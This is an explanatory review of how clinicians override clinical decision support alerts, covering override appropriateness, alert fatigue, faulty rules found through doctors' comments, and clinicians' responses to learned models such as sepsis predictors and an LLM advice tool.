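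Some overrides postpone a decision without rejecting the alert's advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, which users overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 88% of those overrides, the user postponed the decision by choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient".

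### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers check the patient's chart to judge whether an override was appropriate. Cho and colleagues had six clinicians write the criteria for judging overrides of kidney alerts. Reviewers looked at six months of kidney function, then searched the notes for evidence supporting the doctor's stated reason, and then checked whether the patient had already tried a substitute drug. Most of the overrides they accepted involved a temporary dip in kidney function or a value close to the threshold.

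*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies that used criteria of this kind. Overall override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The ranges were wider for some types of alert.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
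|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Age-related (older patients) | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The last range should be wider still, because the review's detailed results include a study in which only 12% of kidney overrides were appropriate.

Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely (kappas of 0.79 to 0.97), so they applied their own hospital's criteria consistently. But another hospital might have judged the same overrides differently, and hospitals also differ in which alerts they switch on. The ranges therefore aren't evidence that doctors in one place have better judgement than doctors in another.

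An override can be judged "appropriate" even if the patient was harmed. Only five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and all five reported an increase with inappropriate overrides.

### Two hospitals with opposite results

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and found 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The department's physicians followed 13 of these and overrode 15. They also overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts. About 96% of their overrides were therefore justified, even though they overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

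Cho and colleagues found that prescribers in Boston overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts. Reviewers considered only 85 of the 289 overrides they examined (29.4%) appropriate. The other hospital had a higher override rate, but its overrides were usually appropriate.

The doctors in Seoul didn't necessarily have better judgement, because the share of overrides that are right also depends on how many alerts are relevant. If a doctor overrides nine alerts in ten without reading them, 93% of her overrides will be right when 7% of the alerts are relevant, but only 30% will be right when 70% are relevant.

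To measure doctors' judgement, researchers need separate override rates for relevant and irrelevant alerts. Doctors in Seoul overrode 54% of the relevant alerts and 96% of the irrelevant ones, so they did distinguish between them to some extent. Cho and colleagues reviewed only overridden alerts in Boston, so nobody can calculate these rates there. In their sample, the most frequent overriders rejected 95.0% of their alerts and the other prescribers 78.9%, but the share of overrides that were appropriate was almost the same (28.4% and 31.6%).

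Neither study covers a typical set of alerts. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, because they expected these to be less relevant, and left out drug interactions. Their reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant (a kappa of 0.47) and even less on whether the physician had responded well (0.28). Cho and colleagues sampled only prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts. They sometimes couldn't find evidence in the chart for a reason the doctor had given, so a few of the "inappropriate" overrides may have been based on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

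The number of overrides depends on how researchers define an override. Some doctors in Seoul cancelled an order after an alert and then entered it again. Park and colleagues counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. By that definition, doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts that the computer log recorded as not overridden.

An alert may be worth keeping even when few of its warnings are relevant. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician described false positives as tolerable when the danger was serious.

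### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard alerts, including important ones, after seeing too many that don't matter. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms. One is overload, in which a busy clinician can't spare the effort to separate informative alerts from the rest. The other is desensitization, in which a clinician sees the same alert so often that they stop responding to it. Lighter workloads would help with overload but wouldn't stop clinicians from becoming desensitized to a repeated alert.

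Software at the Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. About 80% of all alerts, inpatient and outpatient, warned of duplicate drugs, and some had trivial causes. For example, a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up nine milligrams of warfarin could set off several. Doctors overrode 95.2% of the 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79% appropriate. They judged 86% of the overrides of duplicate alerts appropriate, but only 53% for the two types of allergy alert. Allergy alerts made up less than 1% of the total, so doctors may have been dismissing rare but serious warnings out of habit after seeing many harmless ones.

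A more recent study shows how hard it is to tell whether prescribers override alerts out of habit or judgement. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), Masud, Cimino and Colicchio analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9% when it wasn't.

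Many of these overrides were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the others involved related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues therefore suggest that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts.

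But the figures would look much the same if doctors had stopped reading the alerts. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. Receiving a drug also doesn't prove that a patient tolerated it. Some of the earlier doses may have followed overrides made out of habit, and using those doses to justify fewer alerts would build the habit into the alert rules.

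### Using complaints to find faulty rules

The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts could help developers repair the software, but most contain little information. In the Saudi hospitals, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4%. They typed a reason for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some of the available reasons left the matter to another person, who often couldn't see the reason.

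Doctors' comments can still be very useful. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student noticed that some doctors sounded angry when they overrode alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Cranky comments* by examining 120 rules with at least ten comments each. For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer then checked the conclusions.

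Sixty-two rules malfunctioned, each producing at least one alert that contradicted its stated logic. Another 13 did not account for important information in the chart. Together, these 75 rules made up 27% of all the rules that produced an alert during the study, including those with too few comments to review.

One rule, meant to warn about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin, also triggered an alert when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After developers corrected this, the rule's alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed it under a different class. A third triggered alerts for blood tests in patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops. Developers fixed that too, but the number of alerts didn't fall significantly.

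The researchers also tested ways to find faulty rules without reading every comment:

| How they ranked the rules | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with "cranky" words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| Classifier trained on labelled comments | 17 | 0.738 |

A random ranking would put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20, so the number of comments did not help identify faulty rules, but their wording did. A comment such as "On carvedilol" comes close to a concept-level correction because it identifies the fact that the rule did not account for.

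A rule can also cause trouble without containing an error. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. They excluded alerts about allergies and drug interactions. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in its logic, but the rise came at about the time the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19, so the alert may have stopped matching how people worked. Mayo had other alerts only because regulations required them, and overrides of those are weak evidence of whether the advice was sound.

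An override rate can reflect the design of an alert as much as its advice. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomized comparison of a redesigned alert recommending beta blockers with a commercial version. Clinicians dismissed the redesigned alert outright in 38% of cases and the commercial one in 72%. They prescribed the drug after 15 of 106 redesigned alerts and none of the 59 commercial ones.

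### What a system would learn from raw overrides

A hospital could train software on the overrides themselves instead of having people read complaints. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists this among proposed remedies for alert fatigue. The software learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and hides the ones that prescriber would probably reject.

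A program trained on these overrides could learn doctors' habit of dismissing alerts out of fatigue. In the Alabama data, a program that hid every kind of alert with an override rate above 98% would hide warnings about life-threatening reactions. Doctors could no longer respond to those warnings, so the program would collect no evidence that hiding them was a mistake.

Fatigue isn't the only source of misleading overrides. In *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues separate five reasons for an override:

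- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't have.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff to act.
- A local protocol requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

An override should directly change the system's estimate of which treatment is better only when the clinician disagrees with the recommendation itself. Suppose the system correctly recommends a heart failure drug, and 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override it because they have never started a patient on it. A system that counted each override as a vote against the drug would stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias".

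Their proposed solution gives more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. The probability that a clinician prefers her own plan is

σ(β × (value of her plan − value of the recommendation)),

where σ is the logistic function and β rises with her skill. If β is near zero, her choice is close to a coin toss and reveals almost nothing about which plan is better. If β is large, she will nearly always choose the better plan, so her choice is strong evidence. Suppose β is 0.5 for the 35 clinicians who overrode the advice and 3 for the 15 who accepted it. Starting from the assumption that the plans are equally good, the overrides pull the estimate one way with a total weight of 17.5 and the acceptances pull it the other way with 45. The system would keep recommending the drug.

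Nobody records β, so the system has to infer it from overrides and patients' later outcomes. If it underestimates a junior doctor, it will discount her objection even when she has found a real error. Singh and colleagues developed the framework at a company that uses it in clinics, and they have not yet reported whether it works.

### Disagreements with learned models

Records of overrides are scarcer for learned models. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 20,707 patients at a cancer centre in Boston. One model read scan reports for signs that a cancer was growing, and another predicted whether the patient would soon change treatment. When both gave a high score, the patient's doctor received an email listing suitable clinical trials and asking whether it was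 reasonable to consider a new treatment.

Doctors sent 254 responses. They agreed with the AI in 181, had already changed the treatment in 29, and disagreed in 44. The researchers checked the charts for the 44 disagreements and found one clear false positive by the AI. In 27 cases, the scans showed a mixed response, slow growth, or uncertain growth. Three patients were too ill for a new treatment, and five disagreements had no obvious explanation.

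Most of the disagreements therefore seem to have been about what the findings meant for treatment, not about a plain misreading. If the centre had retrained the progression model to give the opposite answer in all 44 cases, it might have made the model worse. The developers would have learned more if doctors could have entered "growing, but slowly" instead of only "no".

However, one error in 44 is not the model's error rate, because doctors answered only 12% of the emails. Also, for half the patients in the email group, an assistant checked each message before it was sent and stopped 46 of 1,158 because the AI had raised a false alarm. Enrolment in clinical trials was not significantly higher with the emails (2.20%) than without them (2.03%).

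*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. The model's reported success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect when doctors already suspected sepsis, so a doctor who ignored an alert may have suspected sepsis before it appeared.

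*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of this model on 31,951 hospital stays without showing staff its predictions. The model raised about six false alarms for every true one when only each patient's highest score was counted, and about 24 when every prediction was counted. At the second rate, a doctor who dismissed every alert would be right about 96% of the time but would miss every case the model caught.

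Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a while after dismissing it. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, and the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so muting alerts after a false alarm can hide a later, correct one. The simulation muted alerts after every alarm, whereas a doctor might leave them on after a more convincing one.

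Better models may reduce such disagreements. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) describes two emergency departments that added a language model to their sepsis predictor to read clinical notes when the prediction was uncertain. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The time to antibiotics didn't change significantly. The study compared two periods and measured usefulness by clinicians' replies, so it can't show whether clinicians were right to agree more often.

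The most encouraging figures on survival come from TREWS, a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to confirm or ignore alerts. Those who confirmed quickly may have had clearer cases or more time, and their patients might have done better anyway.

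*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, examined how clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya responded to both good and bad advice from a model. The clinicians could press a button to get advice on their notes from GPT-4o, now an old model. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these visits and judged the model's advice potentially harmful in 115. In 67 of those (58%), the clinician's final notes fully or partly reflected the advice. When the model gave helpful advice about a potentially harmful plan of the clinician's own, clinicians kept the plan in 362 visits and reduced the risk in only 118. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

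That comparison may make the clinicians look more gullible than they were. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to flag something already in the clinician's notes, such as a wrong treatment. In those cases, a clinician who kept her own plan would count as having followed harmful advice. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the model's advice, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better with the tool than without it.
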